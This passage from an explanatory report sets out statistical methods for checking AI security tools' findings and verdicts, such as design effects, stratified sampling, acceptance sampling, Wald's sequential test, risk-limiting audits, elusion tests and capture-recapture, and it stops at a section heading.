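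The 5 points are a worst case, and the margin that Xu and colleagues achieved was under 2 points because nearly all the weaknesses were valid. But 385 reviews give this precision only for one share across the whole list. They do not give it for each level of severity, and five points is far too coarse to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 4%. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes 1,537 reviews. (Deciding whether to accept or reject a whole batch requires a different calculation.)

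### Findings that share a cause

Fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, tends to produce thousands of crashing inputs. *GPTrace* (2025) points out that many of them trigger the same bug. If twenty findings share a root cause, a reviewer who has judged the first can nearly predict the verdicts on the other nineteen. Reviewing them therefore provides much less information about the tool than reviewing twenty unrelated findings would.

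The design effect measures this loss. It is the variance of an estimate under the sampling method actually used, divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For groups, or clusters, of equal size *m*, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ*, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of all variation that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

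*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, reported a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. Each of its 120 prompts received 20 answers, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, and the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. If reviewers checked 20 findings from each of 20 software projects, with the same correlation within projects, the 400 findings would carry as much information as 68 independent ones. At 85% validity, the margin of error would grow from 3.5 percentage points to 8.5.

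The *ρ* of 0.258 may not hold for security findings, so it needs checking before it is used for them. For true duplicates, *ρ* is close to 1, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that each cluster then counts as a single observation. In that case, the 400 findings would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones.

Attack prompts for AI models have the same problem because testers write many of them from a fairly small number of templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting the effective sample size into an ordinary binomial formula is only a first approximation. It recommends a model that lets the success rate vary between clusters.

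However, CMS's guidance makes clear that a random draw from a list is still random when some items on it are similar. If reviewers draw 400 findings individually from a frozen frame of 10,000, the ordinary standard error is correct for the share of valid findings among those 10,000, duplicates included. The design effect matters when reviewers take whole clusters, such as every finding in 20 projects, or when they want to know how the tool will perform on the next project.

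Reviewers often have a good reason to check several findings in the same project, since building and running an unfamiliar project can take longer than checking one more finding in it. Spreading the reviews over more projects still gives a much larger effective sample. With the same correlation of 0.258, 400 reviews spread over 80 projects, five in each, would be equivalent to 197 independent reviews, nearly three times as many as with 20 reviews in each of 20 projects.

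Merging duplicates before freezing the sampling frame also helps, but the merging is never complete. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for bug-finding models, groups crashes by a signature taken from the crash report. One defect can have several signatures if the program reaches it by different routes. Determining whether two crashes share a cause takes manual analysis, and doing that for all findings is impractical.

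### Dividing the reviews by severity

A stratified sample divides the frame into subgroups and draws a separate random sample from each. For example, a frame might contain 10,000 findings, of which 500 are rated critical, 2,500 high and 7,000 lower. Earlier experience suggests that 70% of the critical findings are valid, 85% of the high ones and 95% of the rest, or 91.25% overall. The reviewers have time to check 400 findings.

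The estimate for the whole list is the average of the three strata's valid shares, weighted by stratum size. Its variance is the sum of *W*²*S*²/*n* over the strata, where *W* is a stratum's share of the list, *n* is its number of reviews, and *S* is the standard deviation of its verdicts (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a valid share *p*). This formula omits the finite-population correction, which would lower the overall errors here by about 2%.

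Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the findings. Neyman allocation minimises the variance. At the minimum, one more review must reduce the variance by the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a review would help. This happens when each stratum's number of reviews is proportional to its size times its standard deviation:

reviews in stratum *h* = 400 × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / (sum of *N* × *S* over all strata)

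*N* × *S* is 500 × 0.458 = 229 for the critical findings, 893 for the high ones and 1,526 for the rest. The 400 reviews therefore divide into about 35, 135 and 230 respectively.

| | Proportional | Neyman | More for critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical findings reviewed | 20 | 35 | 160 |
| High | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Lower | 280 | 230 | 140 |
| Standard error, whole list | 1.38 points | 1.32 points | 1.58 points |
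| Margin of error, critical only | ±20 points | ±15 points | ±7 points |

A simple random sample of 400 would have a standard error of 1.41 points, so the best possible division of the reviews reduces the standard error by less than a tenth of a point. The share of critical findings that are valid could still be anywhere from about 55 to 85%.

Experiments on AI outputs also found little benefit from refining how the sample was divided among groups. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped a model's exam answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with proportional numbers and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. The Neyman figure depended on knowing the true variation in each group. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), sampling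 two strata at different rates saved at most 12.9% of the human reviews.

In practice the standard deviations are guesses, and a bad guess can make the estimate less accurate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used an automated scorer's confidence to decide how many answers people should review in each group. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, compared with proportional allocation. In the worst case, the scorer's confidence in its top group of answers was nearly total, so the rule cut that group from 25 reviews to five, but people accepted only 77% of the answers in it.

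Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation across groups of items with similar automatic scores. Grouping by score helped much more than grouping by severity does in the example above. For one system, sampling without groups produced nearly three times the squared error. A security team that wants a more accurate estimate of the overall rate from the same number of reviews should therefore group findings by something that predicts validity well, perhaps whether the tool reproduced the finding.

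The main reason to stratify by severity is to get enough reviews where mistakes do the most harm. A false critical finding can take engineers away from other urgent work, and the list has only 500 critical findings. Moving 125 reviews to the critical stratum, as in the last column of the table, cuts its margin of error from 15 points to 7. It also raises the standard error for the whole list from 1.32 points to 1.58, but most teams would probably accept that.

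A team that doesn't trust its guesses can review a small pilot sample first and use those verdicts to decide how to divide the remaining reviews. Liu and colleagues found that a cautious version of this method reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with relying on the scores alone. But using a pilot makes the analysis harder. When the researchers pooled the pilot with the later reviews, their ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time.

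### Weighting an unequal sample

With 160 critical, 100 high and 140 lower findings reviewed, a critical finding has a 32% chance of selection, a high one 4% and a lower one 2%. Critical findings are therefore overrepresented in the sample, and any overall figure has to correct for this. The Horvitz-Thompson method does so by weighting each reviewed finding by one divided by its chance of selection. A critical finding counts as 500/160 = 3.125 findings on the list, a high one as 25 and a lower one as 50.

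If the valid shares are as expected, reviewers will confirm 112 critical findings, 85 high ones and 133 lower ones. The estimated number of valid findings on the list is

112 × 3.125 + 85 × 25 + 133 × 50 = 350 + 2,125 + 6,650 = 9,125

which is 91.25% of 10,000, the true share. Someone who ignored the weights would divide the 330 confirmed findings by 400 and report 82.5%. That implies 1,750 false findings on the list when there are 875. The usual margin around the 82.5% would be under 4 points, so the interval would miss the true share entirely, and a larger sample with the same proportions would only narrow it around the wrong number.

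The same method works when every finding has its own chance of selection, such as one based on how many machines run the affected software. It can also correct for duplicates. A bug listed twenty times has twenty chances of selection, so a reviewer who wants to count distinct bugs should also divide each copy's weight by twenty.

The weights give an unbiased estimate only if every finding's chance of selection is known and greater than zero. CMS requires the same of its auditors, though it allows the chances to differ. If a team never reviews low-severity findings, it can't use weights to estimate anything about them. Weights also can't correct the published figures for Claude's candidates, because nobody knows how likely each candidate was to reach a reviewer.

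Large weights also magnify the effect of the reviewer's mistakes. In this example, one wrong verdict on a critical finding moves the overall estimate by 0.03 points, while one on a lower-severity finding moves it by half a point. A reviewer who rushes through the lower-severity findings because they seem unimportant can therefore distort the overall estimate the most.

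## Deciding whether to accept a batch of results

People who act on a batch of results often need to know only whether to rely on it or have someone check all of it, not its exact error rate. The sample that Xu and colleagues checked, for example, implied that 2.8% of the entries in their list of weaknesses were wrong. A researcher counting common types of bug could probably accept that error rate, but a company that automatically patches its software based on each entry might not.

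Factories had the same problem with deliveries of parts. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out the solution now known as acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample and uses the result to accept or reject the whole lot. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, the US military first used the method on bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

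The inspector uses the number of defects in the sample only to decide whether to accept the lot, sample more of it or inspect all of it. Dodge and Romig (1941) stress in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* that this number does not serve as an estimate.

A simple sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size *n* and the acceptance number *c*, which is the most defects the sample can contain for the lot to pass. For a security assessment, the lot is a batch of verdicts and a defect is a wrong verdict. Any plan carries a consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a batch with an error rate the user has called intolerable, and a producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a batch that is good enough. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values of 1 to 20% for each. A plan's operating characteristic curve shows its chance of accepting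 a batch at every possible error rate.

### The 299-verdict plan

Suppose a team wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the verdicts in a large batch are wrong, and will accept no errors in its sample. If exactly 1% are wrong, each verdict drawn at random has a 99% chance of being right, so the chance that all *n* are right is 0.99ⁿ. This must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

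The team therefore has to check 299 verdicts and find every one of them right.

After *n* checks without an error, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. This follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small error rate *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can't rule out a complication rate of 3%. A security team that can tolerate only 0.1% wrong verdicts needs about 3,000 checks without an error.

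Small batches need fewer checks, but not many fewer. A batch of 1,000 takes 258 and a batch of 300 takes 189.

The 5% is the chance that a batch with 1% errors passes. It is easily misread as the chance that a batch that passed is bad. If a tool produced only batches with 1% errors, about one in twenty would pass, and all of those would be bad.

### What a zero-error plan costs

With the 299-verdict plan, the team would reject many good batches. If only 0.5% of verdicts are wrong, half the tolerable rate, the chance of 299 clean checks is 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, so the team would reject such a batch about 78% of the time. Plans that allow a few errors in a larger sample give the same protection against bad batches and lead the team to accept good ones more often. This table shows the chance of accepting a batch under each of three plans.

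| True share of wrong verdicts | 299 checked, none wrong | 628 checked, up to 2 wrong | 1,049 checked, up to 5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The smallest sample often doesn't lead to the least checking overall, because someone has to check the rest of every rejected batch. Dodge and Romig calculated this for lots of 1,000 pieces from a factory with a 0.45% defect rate. A plan that allowed no defects in a sample of 75 rejected 29% of lots and led to 340 inspections per lot on average. Allowing two defects in a sample of 170 cut the average to 205. The difference is larger for a batch of 10,000 verdicts of which ten are wrong, where the 299-verdict plan leads to about 2,800 checks on average and the 628-verdict plan to fewer than 900.

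Checking rejected batches in full limits the errors that remain. If reviewers correct every error they find in those batches, the remaining errors are all in accepted batches, which are mostly good. By NIST's formula for average outgoing quality, the 299-verdict plan applied to batches of 10,000 would leave at most about 0.12% of verdicts wrong in the long run, however bad the incoming batches were.

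Dodge and Romig thought it did not matter whether the producer or the customer inspected a rejected lot, since the customer would probably pay for the inspection either way. It matters much more when the customer is a volunteer who maintains free software and did not ask for the findings.

### Stopping when the result pleases

A reviewer using the 299-verdict plan can safely stop at the first error, because the batch has already failed. The plan's guarantee no longer holds if the team then draws another sample from the same batch. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a team that draws up to five fresh samples of 299 has a 22% chance of getting one without errors and accepting the batch.

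Adding to the same sample has the same flaw, although it seems more respectable. Suppose the team finds an error among its first 299 verdicts and continues to 473, where one error would be allowed. If it has found two by then, it continues to 628, where two would be allowed, and so on up to 1,049. Each of these six plans has a consumer's risk of 5% when used alone. Trying them in turn and stopping at the first pass raises the risk to about 13%, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. With no limit on the sample size, the team would eventually accept the batch.

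An inspector can draw a second sample without breaking the guarantee if the plan allows for it from the start. In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, the inspector checks the whole batch if the first sample is poor and draws a second sample if the first is middling. Both sample sizes and both limits are fixed in advance so that the total risk stays at the chosen level.

### A test that allows a look after every verdict

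Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, went further, with a test that the user can consult after every single item. The user picks two error rates, one intolerable and one hoped for, here 1% and 0.1%. A running score, *T*, starts at 1. After each check, the reviewer multiplies *T* by the probability of that result at the hoped-for rate divided by its probability at the intolerable rate:

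- for a right verdict, *T* is multiplied by 0.999/0.99 = 1.0091
- for a wrong verdict, *T* is multiplied by 0.001/0.01 = 0.1

The team accepts the batch once *T* reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk. In the following run, the 151st verdict is wrong.

| Verdicts checked | Wrong so far | *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.009 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.47 |
| 150 | 0 | 3.89 |
| 151 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.50 |
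| 587 | 1 | 20.1 |

Without the error, the team could have accepted the batch after checking 332 verdicts. That is 33 more than the fixed plan requires, because the test lets the team look at the results at any time and continue after an error. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the test needs about 445 checks on average. At 0.5%, *T* tends to shrink, and many such batches would end in a full check. Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the user stops checking and rejects the batch.

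The test is valid because *T* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the expected value of *T* never changes. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't borrow has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars, however they decide when to quit. If more than 1% of verdicts are wrong, *T* falls on average and the chance is smaller. Mathematicians call a score that stays level or falls on average a supermartingale, and *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) traces the one in twenty limit to Ville's inequality.

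Wald and Wolfowitz proved that Wald's test needs no more observations on average than any other test with the same two risks, when the true rate is one of the two being compared.

### Election audits that can grow into a full count

Election officials use the same mathematics to check voting machines against paper ballots. A risk-limiting audit starts with a small random sample of ballots and continues until either the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or officials have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported winner actually lost.

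*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) gives a version that observers can follow with pencil and paper. For a candidate with a reported 60% of the vote, each ballot for that candidate multiplies *T* by 1.18 and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. The audit ends if *T* rises above 9.9, for a risk limit of 10%, and turns into a full hand count if *T* falls below 0.011. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough to end the audit. It takes 120 ballots on average if the winner really has 60%, but 3,860 if the winner has 52%. The total number of ballots cast again hardly matters, and about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

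Another version of the audit compares the machine's reading of each sampled ballot with a person's, which makes it closer to a review of machine verdicts. In an election with 10,000 ballots and a margin of 500 votes, the audit can stop after 96 ballots if none shows a discrepancy. If the machine read a vote for a loser as a vote for the winner, the audit needs 140 more ballots. A smaller error in the winner's favour adds 28, and errors against the winner shorten the audit. A security team could likewise give more weight to a "harmless" verdict on a real flaw than to a false alarm, provided it set the weights before drawing the sample.

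Later audits improve on Wald's fixed guess about the true rate. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes the ALPHA test, which can use the ballots already seen to update the guess for the next one. A poor guess only makes the audit longer, but each guess must be made before seeing the ballot it applies to. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) tested a variant that used whichever vote share best fitted the whole sample so far, including the latest ballot. This variant no longer limited the risk automatically, so the stopping threshold had to be recalculated.

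ALPHA also accounts for auditors not drawing the same ballot twice. If a batch of 10,000 verdicts contains 100 wrong ones and reviewers have found one in the first 300, the other 9,700 must contain 99, so the rate to test against is now 1.02%. This rate changes slightly with every check.

Teams of reviewers usually work in rounds, not one item at a time, and some audit methods depend on a fixed schedule of rounds. According to *PROVIDENCE* (2022), the MINERVA method has a proven risk limit when officials set the schedule before drawing any ballots. *PROVIDENCE* offers a more flexible alternative, which Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used. Lindeman and Stark say that auditors who sort a round's ballots for convenience must finish the whole round before deciding whether to stop. Reviewers who sort their sample by software project need the same rule, or the outcome will depend on the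 first few projects.

These audits depend on a reliable record of the original evidence and a full count that people can carry out, and security teams may lack either. Lindeman and Stark say that paperless voting machines can't be audited this way. Neither can a tool that keeps its verdicts but discards the AI model's responses or the files that caused the crashes. A full count can also be impractical, since experts can't quickly check the 31,590 candidates that remained unreviewed on Anthropic's list in November. If a team can't accept a batch and can't check all of it, it has to treat the findings as unconfirmed leads.

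### The risk that more sampling cannot reduce

Financial auditors separate two sources of error. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, defines sampling risk as the possibility that the sample leads to a different conclusion from the one the auditor would reach by checking everything in the same way. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong. An auditor may choose the wrong procedure, or look straight at a false entry and fail to recognise it. (This is the wording in force until 15 December 2026, when an amendment takes effect.)

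The standard's example of acceptable sampling risk is a smaller version of the 299-verdict plan. If an auditor can tolerate 5% of transactions breaking a company's rules and finds no violations among 60, the risk of wrongly accepting the records is 4.6%. With one violation the risk would be 19%, and the standard leaves the decision to the auditor's judgement. Two violations would normally be too many. An item the auditor can't examine ordinarily counts as a violation. If a zero-error plan for security findings used the same rule, a single finding that nobody could reproduce would fail the batch.

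Checking more findings does not reduce nonsampling risk. A reviewer who checks that a crash reproduces, but not whether an attacker could cause it, will make the same mistake whether they review 299 findings or all 10,000. Dodge and Romig's calculations assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect. The PCAOB's formula for combining risks treats nonsampling risk as negligible, and according to the standard, good planning and supervision can reduce it to that level. This is hard to believe of security reviews, where competent experts disagree about whether a bug is a vulnerability. If reviewers miss some wrong verdicts, 299 checks that find no errors no longer provide 95% confidence.

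### One critical flaw in a good batch

Acceptance sampling controls the error rate, but a single error can matter more than the rate. A batch of 10,000 "harmless" verdicts might contain ten wrong ones, one of which hides a flaw that would let an attacker take over the whole network. The batch's 0.1% error rate is well within the 1% standard, and it would pass the 299-verdict plan about three times in four. The sample would have a 3% chance of including the dangerous verdict. Reviewers would need to check 9,500 verdicts to have a 95% chance of including it.

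Under AS 2315, auditors individually examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself, and sample only from the rest. Dodge and Romig likewise warned that sampling may not suit vitally important characteristics when full inspection is feasible. A security team can check every verdict on its most exposed or valuable systems and draw its sample of 299 from the others. It should choose those systems by what an attacker could do with them, because the machine's severity rating will be too low when it has misclassified a critical flaw as harmless.

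The team should also find out why each wrong verdict was wrong. Under AS 2315, auditors should consider the nature and cause of errors as well as their number, and treat fraud as more serious than an honest mistake. If an automated judge marked a refusal as a successful attack because it quoted the request, the judge probably made the same error elsewhere. Reviewers can then search the whole batch for other refusals that quote the request.

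### When the tool or its targets change

Factories save effort by checking less when a supplier has a good record. ISO's acceptance sampling standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), has rules for switching to smaller samples after consistently good results and to stricter inspection after bad ones. The latest edition adds a procedure for skipping inspection of some lots. But the standard is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process.

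A new model version, or even new instructions to the same model, can change which mistakes an AI security tool makes, so ten good batches from the old version are weak grounds for checking the next batch less. The team can record the version behind every verdict and return to full-sized samples after each change. ISO has a separate standard for this situation, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), which covers isolated lots and short series where the switching rules don't apply. Running the new version on old cases with known answers may reveal a change sooner, though it can't show how the new version will perform on unfamiliar software.

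If a new version of the assessment system takes over partway through a batch, a random sample still supports a conclusion about the batch as a whole, but not about each part. If the new version produced 1,000 of the 10,000 verdicts, only about 30 of the 299 checks will cover its verdicts. Even if those 30 checks find no errors, the new version's error rate could be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

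Error rates can also vary between kinds of target. If medical devices make up a tenth of the batch, for example, nearly 10% of their verdicts could be wrong while the overall error rate stays just under 1%. Dodge and Romig advised against mixing products made under different conditions in one lot. Here, that would mean a separate batch for each combination of target type and tool version. With five types and two versions, the 299 checks become 2,990. A team that can't do that many checks could keep the 1% standard for the groups where mistakes are most dangerous and accept 5% for the others, which takes 59 clean checks per group.

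## Estimating what the assessment missed

A team that reviews every reported finding can work out the assessment's precision but learns nothing about its recall, because the flaws the tool missed are not among the findings. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that this holds whenever a program selects items and people check only those. Reviewers who look only at the findings would see the same thing whether the tool missed nothing or every item it passed over had a flaw, so they can't rule out the second possibility. The outside firms could review all 37,966 of Claude's candidates and still not know how many flaws Claude had overlooked in the same code.

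### Verification bias

Medical researchers have this problem when a test result decides who gets the definitive examination. They call the resulting error verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
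|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But few people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so that figure leaves out most of the cancers the scan missed. Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction assumes that the people who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. It scales up each row, as in the last column, and estimates that the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

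A review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this mistake, verification bias, in 54% of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. A security team that checks only reported findings has an extreme form of it. The assessment's apparent recall is always 100%, and the correction can't help because the second row contains no checked cases to scale up.

### What counts as a negative

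To check negatives, a team needs a list of them. Attacks on AI models produce one automatically, since every attempt leaves a transcript and gets a verdict. Reviewing a sample of that list can reveal successful attacks that the judge missed, but not attacks that nobody tried.

A source-code search has no natural list of non-findings, so the team has to divide the code into units such as files, functions or endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests). A file can contain several flaws, so counting the unflagged files that have a flaw can undercount the missed flaws. Files that already have findings need checking too. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C files that had one known flaw each, but only 39% in files that had nine. A more useful unit is probably an endpoint combined with one type of flaw, such as "login page, database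 injection".

Negatives are much harder to check in code than in transcripts. A reviewer can often read a transcript in minutes, but has to search an endpoint from scratch before calling it free of flaws, and may overlook the same flaws as the tool. The number of missed flaws that such a review finds is best treated as a minimum.

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers who hand over documents in a lawsuit use search terms or software to pick the relevant ones from collections too large to read. Elusion is the proportion of the discarded documents that are relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample of them. A January 2023 order in a patent case over neck-worn fans required the company Deal Genius to run such a test, according to a decision on FindLaw. The law firm Sidley explains that the discarded documents include those that matched a search term but were judged irrelevant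 by a person. The equivalent set in a security assessment would include findings that the tool's own triage step dropped before anyone saw them.

Suppose an automated judge has labelled 50,000 attack transcripts harmless. A team reviews 600 of them at random and finds that 3 are harmful:

elusion = 3 / 600 = 0.5%

estimated misses = 50,000 × 0.5% = 250

The exact 95% interval for 3 out of 600 runs from 0.10 to 1.45%, which is roughly 50 to 730 missed transcripts. If people have also confirmed 400 of the successes that the judge did report, then

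recall = 400 / (400 + 250) = 62%

With 730 misses the recall would be 35%, and with 50 it would be 89%. An interval less than 1.5 points wide for elusion has become one more than 50 points wide for recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of encouraging people to confuse the two. Legal reviewers even developed what *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two points at 95% confidence. Two points of 50,000 transcripts is 1,000 transcripts, or two and a half times as many as the confirmed successes. (The two points are a worst case. At an elusion of 0.5%, a sample of 2,399 would put recall between about 48 and 76%.)

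Each of the three harmful transcripts stands for 83 on the full list, so a second person should check them. If one turned out to be harmless, the estimated recall would rise from 62% to 71%. ACEDS, an association of legal-discovery specialists, warns that reviewers may be biased if they know that the machine labelled everything in the sample harmless.

### Why rare misses are expensive

The uncertainty about recall depends mainly on how many misses the sample contains, and this one has only three. To estimate recall to within about 10 points in this example, the team would need to find around 20 misses, which would take about 4,000 reviews.

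A small sample may well contain no misses. The lexical matcher described earlier missed 7 successes among the 972 attacks it reported as failures. A random sample of 100 of these attacks would have included none of the seven 47% of the time, and the matcher's estimated recall would then have been 100% when it was really 85%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system a reason to keep the sample small. Small samples can also bias the estimate. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall is 25%, but estimates based on 100 documents from each pile average 31%.

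Even if all 600 transcripts had been harmless, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 250 misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that, whatever method reviewers use, they can rule out *m* misses among *N* negatives, wherever those misses might be, only by checking a number of negatives proportional to *N*/*m*. This holds even if they have already checked every reported finding.

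The team can still get a better estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily from transcripts that scored close to the judge's threshold for "harmful". Suppose 2,000 of the transcripts scored just below the threshold and contain 200 of the 250 misses. The team reviews 170 of them and 430 of the other 48,000, then weights the results to account for the different sampling rates. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 143 to 86. A simple random sample would need about 1,600 reviews to do as well.

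This works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and it doesn't improve the worst case. If reviewers check 430 of the transcripts that the judge classified with high confidence and find them all harmless, the rest of that group could still contain about 330 misses.

### Planting flaws

A team can also measure recall by running the tool on code with known flaws and calculating the share it finds. DARPA, the US defence research agency, planted flaws in open-source projects for its AI Cyber Challenge. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, an article by Aggarwal and Singh for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, reports that the best systems found 37% of the planted flaws in 2024 and 86% a year later.

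These figures measure how well the tools detect planted flaws, which may be easier to find than real ones because the real flaws left in a mature project have survived years of testing. The winning systems also found 18 real flaws. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, a recall of 86% would imply only about 21 real flaws in total, which seems far too low for software of this size.

Planted flaws can also differ in kind from real ones. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, object that widely used benchmarks test for common flaws such as database injection. The flaws that matter most to a particular company may be gaps in its own permission system, which no outsider would think to plant. The number of planted flaws also matters, as the results for files with one and nine flaws show.

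Even the list of planted flaws can be wrong. The researchers behind *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted rule violations in records of AI agents' trades and then found a defect in their own answer key. They afterwards accepted a test case only if separately written checking programs found exactly the planted violations. That was possible because they had only four rules to check in each domain. Nobody has a program that can confirm that a large piece of software contains no flaws other than the planted ones. A team can therefore use planted flaws to measure recall, but it shouldn't count every other finding as false. (Planted errors can also test the reviewers, which is a separate use.)

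### Using flaws that people have already fixed

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used confirmed security tickets at their employer, Airbnb, instead of planting flaws. The tickets came from bug bounties, outside penetration tests and the company's own engineers. Each flaw was in the code just before its fix and gone just after, so the researchers could reconstruct the code that contained it.

In one test, an AI model reviewed the code change that had introduced the flaw. In the other, it searched the whole repository from just before the fix. Neither test gave the model the ticket. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the model's findings would have largely fixed the flaw. The table gives the share of known flaws that each model found, with 95% intervals.

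| Model | Reviewing the code change (40 flaws) | Searching the repository (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% (38–67%) | 61% (47–74%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32% (20–48%) | 71% (58–82%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 18% (9–32%) | 37% (25–51%) |

Newer models have since replaced all three, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores. The intervals are wide because there were so few flaws, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

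The study measures only recall, because the tickets cover only flaws that somebody had found. A finding that matches no ticket could be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had reported. In one case, a model missed the flaw on the ticket but reported eight missing permission checks on five related endpoints. Those could all have been real, and if so, counting them as errors would have penalised the model for correct findings.

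Even the recall figures are measured only against flaws that Airbnb's testers had already found. If people and models tend to overlook the same flaws, recall on the tickets will be higher than recall on all the flaws in the code. For the repository test, the researchers also kept only flaws that an AI judge, given the ticket, could detect before the fix but not after, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They have not validated the GPT-5.5 judge against human labels at scale, and it scored its own findings in a third of the comparisons.

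### Comparing two tools

A second tool can also supply the known flaws. Biologists call this method capture-recapture, and *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposed applying it to software vulnerabilities. For example, a biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later, 6 of the 62 frogs in a second catch are marked. If the same proportion of all the frogs in the pond are marked, the pond contains 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424 frogs.

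For two tools with *n*₁ and *n*₂ valid findings, *m* of them in common, the formula is

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one tool finds 40 valid flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second tool found 12 of the first tool's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all flaws, its 30 findings imply a total of 100. The two tools together found 58, so about 42 remain. Geer recommends a version of this estimate that works better with small overlaps, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 97 here.

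The formula assumes that the tools find flaws independently, so the second tool is no more likely to find a flaw the first one found than a flaw it missed. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easy for most tools to find and others are hard for all of them. Suppose the code contains another 100 flaws that neither tool can detect. The counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 100 when the true total is 200.

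Such shared blind spots are common. All three models in the Airbnb study consistently missed flaws in business logic, known flaws in outside libraries and flaws involving long chains of data between services. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) cites a study in which six malware scanners gave nearly identical labels for 98% of the files. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that capture-recapture also tends to underestimate the number of remaining faults when people inspect software.

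The estimate itself does not show when this happens. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to count AI agents' actions that were missing from logs, in a test system that kept a separate record of the true number. When two logs lost data in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding the final state of the system the agents had worked on, which is a different kind of evidence, raised this to 269 runs.

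Security teams should likewise compare tools that work differently, such as a model that reads code and a fuzzer that runs it. But if each tool mainly finds flaws that the other rarely does, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate of missed flaws will be too high.

### What low agreement between tools means

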